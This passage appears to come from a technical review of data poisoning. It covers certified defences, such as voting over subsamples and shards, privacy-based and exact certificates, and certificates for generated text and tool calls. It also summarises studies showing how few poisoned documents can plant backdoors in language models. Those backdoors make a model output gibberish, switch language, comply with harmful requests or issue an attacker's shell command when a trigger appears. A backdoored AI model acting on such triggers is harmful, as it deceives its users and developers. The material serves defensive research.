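The interval's length breaks down exactly when the contaminated share reaches α, because the adversary can then supply all the errors that the interval is allowed to miss. A 99% interval therefore breaks down at only 1% contamination. Zhang and colleagues also tried less extreme contamination, such as shifted means and noisier values, on four real datasets. Over most of the range below 10% contamination, the intervals lengthened less than under the severe attack used for comparison, but several still lengthened sharply near 10%.

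Contaminated training data affect the interval's length differently, by changing the model. Zhang and colleagues assume that replacing k of n training examples moves no prediction by more than Lk/n, for some constant L. Apart from sampling error, contaminating a share δ of the training data then changes the length by at most 2Lδ. For one form of regularised median regression, with inputs of length at most 1 and a penalty of 0.1, L is 10, so 1% contamination changes the interval's length by at most 0.2. Ordinary least squares has no such constant if the recorded values are unbounded, since one extreme value can move its predictions any distance. Coverage needs no assumption about L because calibration treats the trained model as fixed.

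### The model must stay fixed

All of these certificates compare one fixed model's performance on two distributions, so they do not cover the difference between a model trained on clean data and one trained on contaminated data, even if the two training distributions are only 1% apart.

Suppose a classifier labels a reading "high" if it exceeds the average of its training data, and the correct rule is "above 0". With unlimited training data from a standard Gaussian, the threshold is 0 and the classifier makes no mistakes. The contamination from the first section, with 1% of the data at 1,000, raises the threshold to 10, and the classifier then mislabels nearly half of clean readings. The bounded-loss certificate still holds for each threshold separately. On test data with the same contamination and correct labels, the classifier with threshold 10 has a measured error of about 49.5%, within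 one percentage point of its clean error of about 50%.

A held-out test set therefore measures the average damage from poisoned training, to within the budget and sampling error. The training set cannot, because a network that has memorised all 50,000 labels has zero measured error on them. A good average test result can still hide failures on rare inputs. It also doesn't limit how much the classifier would change if someone altered another 500 training examples. Bounding that change requires a certificate for the training procedure.

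## Certifying predictions against altered training examples

A certificate for training has to compare the model trained on the given dataset with the model that clean data would have produced. Extending the argument for fixed models by treating the whole dataset as a single random draw rarely works, because the total variation distance between two datasets is usually far larger than the distance between two examples.

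### From one example to a whole dataset

Under the coupling from the first section, all n pairs of clean and contaminated examples agree with probability at least (1 − ε)^n, so the distance between the distributions of the clean and contaminated datasets is at most

1 − (1 − ε)^n.

For ε = 0.0001 and n = 50,000, the expected number of contaminated examples is only five, but the bound is 0.993. If the planted examples never occur in clean data, the distance equals the bound, because the file contains at least one planted example with probability 0.993 when the data is contaminated and 0 when it is clean.

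Training cannot increase this distance, because any event about the trained model is also an event about the dataset and the random numbers used in training. The probability that the trained classifier labels a given photograph "lynx" can therefore differ by at most 0.993 between clean and contaminated data, which rules out almost nothing. The bound falls to 0.05 only if ε is about one in a million, and about 95% of datasets would then contain no contaminated examples.

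Some changes are much milder, but an attacker has no reason to choose them. For example, moving the mean of a Gaussian by 0.00025 standard deviations also changes the distribution of each measurement by 0.0001 in total variation, but it changes the distribution of a dataset of 50,000 such measurements by only 0.022.

If the adversary edits a fixed file, even one altered row could in principle change every prediction of an ordinary model. A certificate therefore needs either a training procedure that limits the influence of each example or a proof that an existing procedure does so.

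### Voting over random subsamples

Bagging (short for bootstrap aggregating) trains many models on random subsamples of the training set and combines their predictions by majority vote. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) proves that bagging limits the effect of altered examples, whatever algorithm trains the individual models.

Suppose each model trains on k rows drawn at random, with replacement, from a file of n rows, and an adversary has replaced r of those rows. To couple a clean subsample with an altered one, draw the same k row numbers from both files. The subsamples can differ only if at least one draw hits a replaced row, so the distance between their distributions is at most

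d = 1 − (1 − r/n)^k.

The replacements can therefore lower the winning label's share of the vote by at most d and raise the runner-up's share by at most d. If the winner leads by more than 2d, the result stands. (These are shares over all possible subsamples, not just the ones drawn.)

With 50,000 photographs, subsamples of 500 and 20 replaced rows, a single draw avoids the replaced rows with probability 0.9996, and all 500 draws avoid them with probability 0.819. The distance d is 0.181, so the winner must lead by more than 0.363. If 75% of the models answer "lynx" and 25% answer "cat", the lead of 0.5 is large enough. The same lead is enough for up to 28 replaced rows, so the certified radius for that photograph is 28. A vote of 65% to 35% has a certified radius of 16.

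Jia and colleagues derive their rule from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Under the lemma, among all events with a given probability under one distribution, the one with the lowest probability under another consists of the outcomes with the highest ratio of first likelihood to second. Here the outcomes are subsamples. Those that contain a removed row can come only from the clean file, those that contain a planted row only from the altered file, and the rest are equally likely under both. In the worst case, every subsample with a removed row had produced a vote for the winner and every subsample with a planted row produces a vote for the runner-up, so exactly d shifts from the winner to the runner-up.

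For replaced rows, this argument gives the same required lead, 2d, as the coupling. It also proves that no smaller lead is sufficient without assumptions about the learning algorithm.

The lemma requires a smaller lead against weaker adversaries. If the adversary can only delete rows, the winner may lose votes, but no inserted rows can win votes for the runner-up, so the required lead in the example falls to 0.181. If the adversary can only insert rows, the required lead is (1 + r/n)^k − 1, or 0.221 in the example.

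Even a unanimous vote has a lead of only 1, so d must stay below one half. This limits the radius to about 0.69n/k, or 69 replaced rows in the example. Smaller subsamples raise the limit but make the individual models less accurate.

Nobody can train a model on every possible subsample, so Jia and colleagues train 1,000 models and calculate confidence bounds for the vote shares. Their certificates hold for all 10,000 test images at once with 99.9% confidence. If all 1,000 models agree, using these bounds instead of the observed vote shares lowers the radius only slightly, from 69 to 65.

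They tested the method on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, using small convolutional networks and subsamples of 100 examples. The ensemble's certified accuracy, the share of test images it classified correctly with a certified radius of at least 100 examples (0.17% of the training set), was 91.1%. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, starting from a network already trained on other images raised the certified accuracy considerably. The guarantee then assumes that nobody poisoned the earlier training.

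### Voting over disjoint shards

Random subsamples overlap, so one planted example can affect several models. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) avoids this by dividing the training set into disjoint shards and training one model on each. Inserting or deleting an example can then change only one model's vote.

A hash function, which computes a number from the example itself, assigns each example to a shard. For images, Levine and Feizi use the sum of the pixel values. Assigning examples by their position in the file would not work, because one inserted row could move all the later rows to different shards. Training must also be deterministic, so they sort each shard and fix the random seed.

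The certified radius is about half the gap in votes, because a changed vote can take one from the winner and give one to the runner-up. Suppose there are 250 shards, and 150 models answer "lynx" while 100 answer "cat". Changing 25 votes produces a tie. If the tie-breaking rule favours "lynx", the radius is 25, and otherwise it is 24. In general, for a winner with W votes and a runner-up with R votes, the radius is

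(W − R)/2, or (W − R − 1)/2 if the runner-up wins ties,

rounded down. With more than two labels, the smallest such value over all rivals applies.

This radius counts insertions and deletions. Replacing a photograph counts as one deletion and one insertion, since the new version may belong to a different shard, so a radius of 24 covers only 12 replacements.

The certificate is exact for the trained ensemble and needs no confidence level. It is similar in size to the bagging certificate when each model trains on the same number of examples. With 100 shards of 500 photographs each, 20 inserted photographs can affect 20% of the models, compared with 18% under bagging.

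The table gives results from Levine and Feizi. The median radius is the number of changes at which certified accuracy is 50%. The label-only rows come from a variant in which every model learns from all the images without labels, but each uses the labels of only one shard.

| Dataset | Permitted changes | Shards | Clean accuracy | Median radius | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Insertions and deletions | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 | 0.75% |
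| MNIST | Insertions and deletions | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 | 0.85% |
| German traffic signs | Insertions and deletions | 50 | 89.2% | 20 | 0.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | Insertions and deletions | 50 | 70.2% | 9 | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10 | Insertions and deletions | 250 | 55.7% | 5 | 0.010% |
| CIFAR-10 | Labels only | 50 | 90.9% | 25 | 0.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | Labels only | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 | 0.78% |

A model can learn something useful from 20 handwritten digits, but photographs are harder. With 250 shards, each CIFAR-10 model trains on about 200 images and classifies only 35% of test images correctly on its own. The label-only variant does much better because all the models share features learned from the full set of images, but its guarantee doesn't hold if an attacker can alter the images.

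Training time is moderate because each model is trained on little data. The 50 networks for CIFAR-10 take about 75 minutes to train on one graphics processor, and the 3,000 for MNIST take about 13.5 hours. But every prediction requires running all the models.

The loss of accuracy is a bigger obstacle. In *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024) trained networks on all of CIFAR-10. These networks reached 92% accuracy at the lowest level of added noise and 58% at the highest, compared with 70% for the 50-shard ensemble. Their certificate limits the combined size of the changes to the images instead of the number of altered images, so it suits attacks that slightly change many images. Certification required 10,000 models and 1.7 days of processor time.

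### What a certified radius says about the budget

Even if the training file has been altered, the ensemble gives the same prediction as it would have after training on the clean file, provided the two files differ by no more than the certified radius. That prediction may still be wrong, since an ensemble trained on clean data can also make mistakes.

The guarantee extends to backdoors. When a photograph with a small yellow square arrives, the models vote on it, and the winning answer's lead determines the prediction's radius. If the attacker planted no more examples than the radius allows, those examples did not change the answer, even if nobody knows that the square is the trigger. A developer can therefore attach a radius to each prediction and have a person review predictions with a small radius.

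Under strong contamination, the budget is the number of tolerated replacements divided by the number of rows. For 20 replacements among 50,000 rows, it is 0.04%. Under TV contamination, the number of contaminated rows is random, so the budget must be smaller. At ε = 0.04%, the expected number is 20, and about 44% of datasets have more than 20. At ε = 0.02%, only about 0.2% do.

These budgets are far below the 1% used in earlier sections. To tolerate 1% contamination, or 500 replacements among 50,000 photographs, bagging would need subsamples of at most 68 photographs, even with a unanimous vote. Partitioning would need about 2,000 shards of 25 photographs each. Models trained on so few photographs would perform poorly unless they started from features learned from other data.

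A certified radius is a lower bound on how much the training data can be altered without changing a prediction, and the true amount may be much higher. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) studies the true amount for label changes, defined as the fewest altered training labels that allow some classifier in the class to give the attacker's desired answer. In its example, a loan applicant poisons the data to get approved. The paper includes a learning procedure that finds an upper bound on this number. The gap between the two bounds is the most that a better certificate could gain.

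### Certificates from differential privacy

Random noise during training can also limit the influence of each example. Differential privacy, a standard developed to protect the people whose records are in a dataset, requires that replacing one record barely changes the probability of any outcome. For any two datasets A and B that differ in one record, and any set S of possible trained models,

Pr[model from A is in S] ≤ e^λ · Pr[model from B is in S] + δ.

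Smaller values of λ and δ give stronger privacy. (The usual symbol for λ is ε, which here denotes the contamination budget.)

Applying the inequality r times extends it to r replaced records, a property called group privacy. Each step multiplies the bound on the probability by e^λ and then adds δ, so after r steps the factor is e^(rλ) and the added term is δ(e^(rλ) − 1)/(e^λ − 1).

Suppose the two labels are "cat" and "lynx", λ is 0.3, δ is 0.00001, and training on the original file produces a model that answers "cat" with probability 1%. After 13 replacements, this probability is at most 0.01 × e^3.9 plus a small term, or about 49.5%, so "lynx" remains the more likely answer. After 14 replacements, the bound exceeds 50% and the certificate no longer guarantees the prediction.

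Total variation distance alone would give a smaller radius here. One replacement moves the distribution of the trained model by at most about 0.15, and the rule that the lead must exceed twice the distance certifies only three replacements. The privacy guarantee is stronger because it limits ratios of probabilities, so an unlikely answer can't become common after a few replacements.

The exponential factor exceeds three million for 50 replacements at λ = 0.3, which makes larger radii impractical. In 2019, Yuzhe Ma, Xiaojin Zhu and Justin Hsu published a certificate of this kind that bounds the expected test accuracy of privately trained models. Jia and colleagues compared it with bagging on 13,007 images of the digits 1 and 7, choosing privacy parameters that gave the two methods similar clean accuracy. With 50 altered examples, bagging had a certified accuracy of 96.95%, while the privacy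 certificate gave no accuracy guarantee.

### Bounding the loss after outlier removal

Jacob Steinhardt, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang published an earlier approach in 2017 that limits what the attacker can add. The developer discards every example outside a feasible set, such as those too far from the centre of their class, and trains on the rest. According to Jia and colleagues, the 2017 paper derives an approximate upper bound on the loss that any attack within the set can cause.

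A two-class problem with hinge loss illustrates the reasoning. This training loss is never negative, and it is at least 1 for every mistake. Suppose some reference model has an average loss of 0.05 on 50,000 clean examples and a loss of at most 3 on any example in the feasible set. If an attacker adds 500 examples, the reference model's total loss is at most

50,000 × 0.05 + 500 × 3 = 4,000.

Training picks the model with the lowest total loss, so the trained model's total is also at most 4,000. It can therefore misclassify at most 4,000 clean training examples, or 8%. Without the filter, a single planted example could have an unlimited loss, so there would be no bound.

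Levine and Feizi distinguish their own certificate from this kind, which guarantees average accuracy against added examples but does not cover any particular prediction. The guarantee assumes that test data and clean training data come from the same distribution.

The filter is also vulnerable if the developer computes the centre of each class from the contaminated file, because planted examples can move the centre and with it the feasible set. In 2018 Koh, Steinhardt and Liang published stronger attacks that break defences of this type. The calculation above still holds for a feasible set that the attacker cannot influence, but the developer has to know such a set in advance.

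### Following every possible training run

Voting and privacy both change how models are trained. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) instead takes an existing training procedure and calculates bounds on every model it could produce from an altered training file.

Neural networks learn by repeatedly adjusting their parameters to lower the average loss on a batch of examples. The method replaces each parameter with an interval that contains all the values it could have reached. At every step, it bounds each example's contribution to the adjustment, assumes the worst case for the altered examples, and widens the interval accordingly.

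Suppose a batch has 6,000 examples, each contribution lies between −1 and 1, and the adversary controls 60 examples. Replacing them can move the average by at most 60 × 2/6,000 = 0.02. With a step size of 0.1, each step extends the interval by up to 0.002 on each side, which adds up to 0.2 on each side after 100 steps. In practice the interval grows faster, because the contributions of clean examples also depend on parameters that are now uncertain.

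After training, a prediction is safe if the lowest possible score for its label exceeds the highest possible score for every other label. The guarantee assumes a fixed starting point, training settings and order of examples, so it applies to one particular training run.

The interval version typically adds less than twice the running time of ordinary training. Its main weakness is that it treats the parameters as independent. It allows two parameters to rise as far as possible at once, although the 60 examples that would raise one most are seldom the ones that would raise the other most. Sosnin and colleagues found that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes over the data, either of which may reduce accuracy.

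In an experiment on MNIST with altered labels, each image was first reduced to 32 features. Computing the certificates took a few seconds, compared with about 20 hours for an ensemble of 3,000 shard models, but the ensemble certified more predictions at every number of altered labels tested.

Another test used retinal scans and a small network with two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 units. The researchers trained it on most of the disease categories, then added the rarest one while updating only the final layer. With batches of 6,000 scans, certified accuracy stayed above the original model's accuracy until about 600 labels per batch could be wrong. Backdoors were harder to rule out, since certified accuracy fell below 50% when an attacker could change each input value by 0.009 at test time, even with no poisoned training data.

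The researchers also applied the method to a network that predicts steering angles from road images. They updated only its later layers, using a video with difficult lighting, and bounded the squared error when some recorded angles were slightly wrong. These bounds loosened quickly as the permitted angle error grew.

Exact calculation can remove the excess width. In a small test with 128 points, ten parameters and one altered label, the intervals had a total width of 339.7 and took 2.2 seconds to compute. A mixed-integer program, which combines continuous quantities with yes-or-no choices such as whether to alter a given label, reduced the width to 15.3 but took 54 minutes.

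*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) extends the program to include the predictions on test data. Each set of alterations the solver finds is a real attack, and each upper bound it proves on the damage is a valid certificate. When the damage from the strongest attack found equals the upper bound, the worst possible attack is known exactly. If the solver runs out of time first, the certificate still holds but may overstate the damage an attack could do.

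The models in these experiments have a single linear layer, and the training sets contain between 80 and 320 examples. On a set of 100 points in two interlocking half-moons, the solver could prove the exact answer within an hour for at most five altered labels. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100, and about 2.6 × 10²¹ ways to choose five out of 50,000. The method leaves the training procedure unchanged, so it does not reduce clean accuracy.

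Sosnin and colleagues report that earlier approximate certificates, though faster to compute, guaranteed 0% accuracy in all of their settings. Exact certification is therefore useful on small problems, where it can show how much of a certificate's weakness comes from approximation and how much from real vulnerability.

### Certificates for generated text and tool calls

Language models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An altered token changes the context for every later one, so certifying each token separately is not enough. Ghitu and Wicker (2026) adapt voting over shards to this setting in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*.

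A certificate can guarantee stability, meaning that no token in the output can change, or validity, meaning that the attacker cannot produce a particular harmful output, such as advice to mix bleach with ammonia. Many changes of wording are harmless, so validity is often the more useful guarantee and allows a larger radius.

Suppose 20 models vote on the next token. Eight choose "water", seven choose "soap", and the other five choose five different harmless tokens. Changing one vote from "water" to "soap" changes the winner, so the result can't be certified as stable. But to make "ammonia" win from zero votes, the attacker must take votes from both leading tokens. Five changed votes produce a three-way tie, and six make "ammonia" win outright. The algorithm in the paper, Targeted Partition Aggregation, calculates a lower bound on the number of votes the attacker must change by repeatedly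 taking votes from whichever tokens lead.

For a longer passage, each token is chosen by vote before any model generates the next. The radius of the passage is the smallest radius among its tokens. Voting on whole phrases requires fewer rounds, but slight differences in wording may split the vote.

The largest experiment tested tool calls, the structured commands a language model uses to operate other software. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 training examples into 500 shards of 100 and fine-tuned a separate copy of OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on each shard. They counted any other valid tool call as a harmful output. The median radius was 249, just below the maximum of 250. That is about 0.5% of the training set for insertions and deletions, or 0.25% for replacements.

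The ensemble chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. This comparison measures the benefit of training on shards, but not the accuracy lost relative to one model trained on all 50,000 examples. Training and deployment took under two hours on one graphics processor. Running the 500 models one after another raised the response time from 0.3 to 150 seconds, although running them in parallel on enough processors could bring it back to 0.3. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made responses almost six times as fast, but it lowered accuracy to 54% and the median radius to 163.

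All 500 copies start from the same pretrained model, so the certificate covers only the fine-tuning data. A backdoor planted during pretraining could affect every vote.

Results were weaker when the models learned from human preferences between pairs of answers. Ghitu and Wicker used 20 shards and three models with one to four billion parameters. With one changed training example, ordinary shard voting certified that the first token would stay the same for 86% to 95% of prompts. With nine changed examples, it did so for only 10% to 46%. A run-off between the leading tokens raised the range for nine changed examples to 42% to 62%.

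The validity test supplied the beginning of a harmful answer and checked whether an attacker could force the next token. With nine changed training examples, the average certified length was 8 to 9 tokens. This length rose to at least 21 tokens when the certificate covered 100 prompts together, because an attacker with a single budget cannot affect all of them equally.

The researchers also poisoned 10% of the preference data with a real backdoor, far more than any of these certificates allow. In the most successful attack on a single model, the trigger raised the frequency of the attacker's chosen topic by 48.9 percentage points. With the ensemble, the increase was 5.7 points. At 10%, poisoned examples could have reached all 20 shards, so the voting guarantee does not explain the improvement. Each shard model also trained for only 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model, which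 may have left less time to learn the backdoor.

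## When a tiny budget still permits a targeted attack

With a budget of two examples in a million, contamination need not raise a classifier's average error by more than about four in a million. The same budget can be enough to plant a backdoor in a large language model, because a backdoor affects only the few inputs that contain its trigger.

### About 250 documents at every model size

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) pretrained 72 language models to test whether an attacker needs a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters and trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using compute efficiently. The two smaller sizes also trained on half and on double that amount. The researchers scattered 100,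 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and repeated every combination with three random seeds.

The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the generated text (a measure of how unpredictable it is) by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Models of different sizes learned the backdoor after seeing about the same number of poisoned documents.

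In smaller experiments, the researchers resumed training Pythia-6.9B, an open model, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Packing many of them into the same batch made each one less effective, perhaps because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of successive updates. The amount of earlier clean training made little difference.

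Fine-tuning gave similar results. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. Over the same range of clean data, GPT-3.5-turbo needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to learn the switch to German. In a formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to these runs, the number needed rises by only about five when the dataset grows a hundredfold. Training settings mattered more. With 1,000 examples in total, lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number needed from 20 to 90.

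Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors. During pretraining they faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples were spread over the batches. In fine-tuning, a long run of clean examples after the poisoned ones reduced the backdoors' success rate to almost zero. Training on German questions with English answers, which opposes the planted behaviour, also removed most of the effect. The researchers did not test whether the backdoors in their 72 models would remain after realistic post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

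### Harder behaviours and diluted poison

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) likewise found, across 161 fine-tuning runs, that success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share, although no run with fewer than 750 succeeded.

A harder behaviour can require far more poisoned documents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer's command line. The attack counted as successful on a prompt if the agent issued the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts. With 250 poisoned documents the success rate was 0%, and with 2,500 it was at most 1.4% in the finished agents. When 0.1% of the corpus was poisoned, or about 500,000 documents, the success rate for the largest model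 reached 92.7% with one kind of trigger and 10.5% with another. The poisoned models' average scores on standard benchmarks stayed within one percentage point of those of clean models.

These results do not settle whether the number needed for a harder behaviour stays constant as the corpus grows. With 50,000 documents, a model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 20.8%, while a larger model trained on more text reached 0.8%. But Hu and colleagues ran each of these settings only once, and at 0.1% the results for a single setting ranged from 3.8% to 20% across seeds.

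Adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that was told to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and every request for one mentioned the name Michael. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 ordinary lists whose requests mentioned other names or none, which reduced the poisoned share from 100% to 4.8%. With these lists added, the model responded in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to no others.

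The likely reason is that the poisoned examples alone do not separate the trigger from the task. Every one of them contains both the name and a list of numbers, so the model can associate German with number lists, which do not appear in ordinary conversation. Clean lists without the name rule out that explanation. In a simple regression model of this effect, the strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1, is

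1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and a and c describe how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. With the paper's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, a set of 5,000 poisoned examples has a strength of 0.03 on its own and 0.76 with 100,000 clean ones. Fifty poisoned examples stay at about 0.03 however much clean data there is.

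In the experiments, the backdoor also needed at least about 500 poisoned examples to take hold in Qwen3-8B. Unlike related clean data, unrelated clean data did not strengthen this backdoor, and extreme dilution weakened it again once the average batch held less than one poisoned example. The poisoned share alone therefore does not predict whether a backdoor will appear or whether more clean data will help.

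### The contamination budget among inputs with the trigger

None of this contradicts the bounds in total variation distance. Suppose a share ε of the data is poisoned and every poisoned example contains the trigger, while a clean example contains it with probability τ. In Huber's mixture the trigger then appears with probability ε + (1 − ε)τ, and poison makes up

ε / (ε + (1 − ε)τ)

of the examples that contain it. For the largest model of Souly and colleagues, ε is 1.6 in a million. The result depends on how rare the trigger is in clean data:

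| Clean examples with the trigger, τ | Poisoned share of examples with the trigger |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.16% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 14% |
| 1.6 in a million | 50% |
| 1 in 10 million | 94% |
| 1 in a billion | 99.94% |

The examples that contain the trigger form their own Huber mixture, and the right-hand column gives its contamination budget. Without outside knowledge, estimation breaks down at a budget of one half, which this smaller mixture reaches when τ = ε/(1 − ε). If the trigger is any rarer, the theory gives no guarantee for inputs that contain it.

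A targeted attack can leave average error almost unchanged. If a trigger appears in one in a billion clean inputs, a model that fails on every input with the trigger, and on no others, has a clean error of one in a billion. A test set would need about 3 billion clean examples to have a 95% chance of including at least one such input.

A learner that fits its data well will learn the backdoor, because the attacker's answer is correct for more than 99.9% of the training examples that contain the trigger. Collecting more clean data barely changes this. If all documents are equally long, the largest model trained on about 155 million of them. If one clean document in a billion contains the trigger, only 0.15 clean documents with the trigger would be expected in a corpus of that size. The corpus would have to reach 250 billion documents before they matched the 250 poisoned ones in number. A constant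 number of poisoned documents can therefore suffice over a wide range of corpus sizes, but it can suffice at every size only if the trigger never occurs in clean text.

This calculation shows which answer fits the data best, but it leaves open how many examples a network needs to learn that answer. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) studies that question in an exactly solvable model. The clean data come from two Gaussian classes, and the attacker shifts a share π of one class in the direction of the trigger and changes its labels. Clean accuracy then falls only by an amount of order π². For the attack to work on a linear classifier, the shift must grow like π^(−1/2) as π shrinks. If the model also learns a feature that matches the trigger, growth like π^(−1/4) is enough. Cutting the poisoned share by a factor of 10,000 therefore requires a trigger 100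 times as strong for the linear classifier, but only 10 times as strong for the model with the matching feature.

Seddik and Seddik call this mechanism consistent with the near-constant number of poisoned samples needed to backdoor language models. It better explains why backdoors need little poisoned data than why the number is nearly constant, because in their model a trigger of fixed strength fails when the poisoned share of the training data is small enough.

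### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose a general rule for how much poison a single prediction can tolerate. Let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner gives the right answer for a particular input with a fixed probability, say 90%. The conjecture is that with a training set of N examples, no defence can tolerate more than the order of

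N / n

insertions and deletions for that input. Beyond this dose, an adversary who knows the clean distribution can make any learner do no better than a random guess. The statement excludes learners that ignore their data, such as one that always answers "lynx".

Suppose 500 photographs are enough to learn to recognise a lynx. A training set of 50,000 can then tolerate on the order of 100 bad photographs. The intuition is that if one photograph in 500 is bad, a random set of 500 contains about one bad photograph. Voting over disjoint shards comes within a constant factor of this conjectured limit. With 100 shards of 500 photographs each, most of the votes are correct, and the attacker must change a fixed fraction of them to change the result.

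The rule applies to each input separately because some inputs are harder to learn than others. Among handwritten digits, a 1 is usually easier to recognise than an 8, so it should take less poison to make a model misclassify an 8.

Wang and colleagues analyse three kinds of problem:

- The learner knows which inputs belong together in k equally common groups, but not which label goes with which group. Learning takes on the order of k examples, and swapping the labels of two groups, a share 2/k of the data, is enough to defeat any learner.
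- There are m equally common inputs whose labels have nothing to do with one another. Learning takes on the order of m examples, and changing a share of order 1/m is enough.
- Each of k classes is a Gaussian with the same spread in every direction. Learning takes at least on the order of k/D examples, and changing a share of order D/k is enough. Here D is the total variation distance between two Gaussians whose means are as far apart as the difference between the input's distances to the two nearest class centres.

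The third result relies on two general facts about total variation distance. First, telling two distributions apart takes at least on the order of 1/TV examples. Second, by the coupling argument, an adversary can turn N draws from one distribution into N draws from the other by changing N · TV of them on average.

The first fact gives only a lower limit on the number of clean examples needed, and the true number can be as large as 1/TV². This matters for inputs near the boundary between two Gaussian classes. Suppose an input's distances to the two centres differ by 0.025 standard deviations, so D is 0.01. Finding out which centre is nearer takes on the order of 10,000 clean examples, so the conjecture allows about 5 changes among 50,000. But a method that compares the two classes' medians tolerates contamination of order 1%, or 500 changes. The conjecture therefore appears too pessimistic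 for such inputs and, if so, voting over shards is not the best possible defence for them.

If a learner needs fewer examples, the developer can use more shards and certify a larger radius. Wang and colleagues tested this by training the shard models on artificially varied copies of their images. The models reached similar accuracy with half as much data on CIFAR-10 and a quarter to a third as much on German traffic signs. At similar certified accuracy, the ensembles then tolerated about twice as many changes on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on the traffic signs. The tests show that learners that need less data make better certificates, but they cannot rule out another defence that tolerates more changes.

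A tolerable dose that grows with N is compatible with an attack that needs a constant 250 documents, because n depends on the input being attacked. If trigger inputs have clean mass τ and the learner can judge them only from examples with the trigger, it needs on the order of 1/τ clean examples to see even one. The conjectured dose is then about Nτ, the expected number of clean examples with the trigger. For the largest model and a trigger that appears in one example in a billion, this is 0.15, so clean data do essentially nothing to counter the attack. The attack then needs only enough poisoned examples for the network to learn the new behaviour, and that number need not grow with the corpus. For an ordinary input, n stays the same as the corpus grows, so the tolerable dose can rise in proportion to N.

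### Checking counts, groups and rare inputs

Anyone judging a dataset should state the budget as a count as well as a share. The earlier estimate put malicious Wikipedia edits at 0.004% of a recent training set. In a corpus of 155 million documents, that share is about 6,200 documents, or about 25 times the 250 that were enough for the gibberish backdoor.

As the mislabelled lynx example showed, a classifier with a low average error can still fail often on a small group. If the clean error is at most e, the error within a group of clean mass τ can be as high as e/τ. For example, a classifier with an average error of 2% may err on 10% of a group that makes up a fifth of the data. A separate, verified test set for each important group gives a much tighter limit on that group's error. For individual predictions, the certified radius from voting is already expressed as a number of training examples.

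To see which groups are exposed, the developer needs to know their clean mass, which can be estimated from a trusted sample. If a kind of input never appears among 10,000 trusted examples, its clean mass is below 0.03% with 95% confidence. The developer then compares the number of clean examples in the group with the number an attacker could plant. If a class contains 500 genuine lynx photographs and 500 planted photographs labelled "lynx", half of it is contaminated. Adding 4,500 verified lynx photographs lowers the contaminated share to 9%.

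This remedy works only for groups the developer can name. Nobody can collect clean examples of an unknown trigger, so protection against one has to come from limits on who can add data, from the training procedure, or from checks on the finished model's behavior. Training a model on the suspect data alone is not a reliable check, because Clarke and colleagues found backdoors that appeared only after the suspect data was mixed with similar clean data.

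### When the share is the right measure

In problems about averages, the number of planted points would be a poor replacement for total variation distance, because adding clean data from a trusted source reduces the harm a fixed number of them can do. Five hundred planted measurements among 50,000 can move the median of a Gaussian by 0.0127 standard deviations, but among 5 million they can move it by only about 0.00013.

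The overall quality of language models depends on the poison rate in a similar way. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) compared models trained at various poison rates with matching clean models. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text was roughly proportional to a power of ε, with an exponent that changed with model size and training time. They also prove that if the training loss is smooth and has a well-defined minimum, the damage is generally proportional to ε². In that case, reducing the poison rate from 1% to 0.1% reduces the damage a hundredfold.

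Their observed exponents are not whole numbers, which heavy-tailed data could explain. In a regression model that Halder and colleagues solve, a smaller parameter q means heavier tails. When data are plentiful, the added squared error is of order ε^(2−2/q). This is the square of ε^(1−1/q), the rate in robust statistics for estimating a mean when the q-th moment is bounded. If the number of parameters instead grows in proportion to the number of examples, the exponent is q/(q + 2). For q = 4, the two exponents are 1.5 and about 0.67, so a small budget does more harm in the second case, but the harm still shrinks as the budget does.

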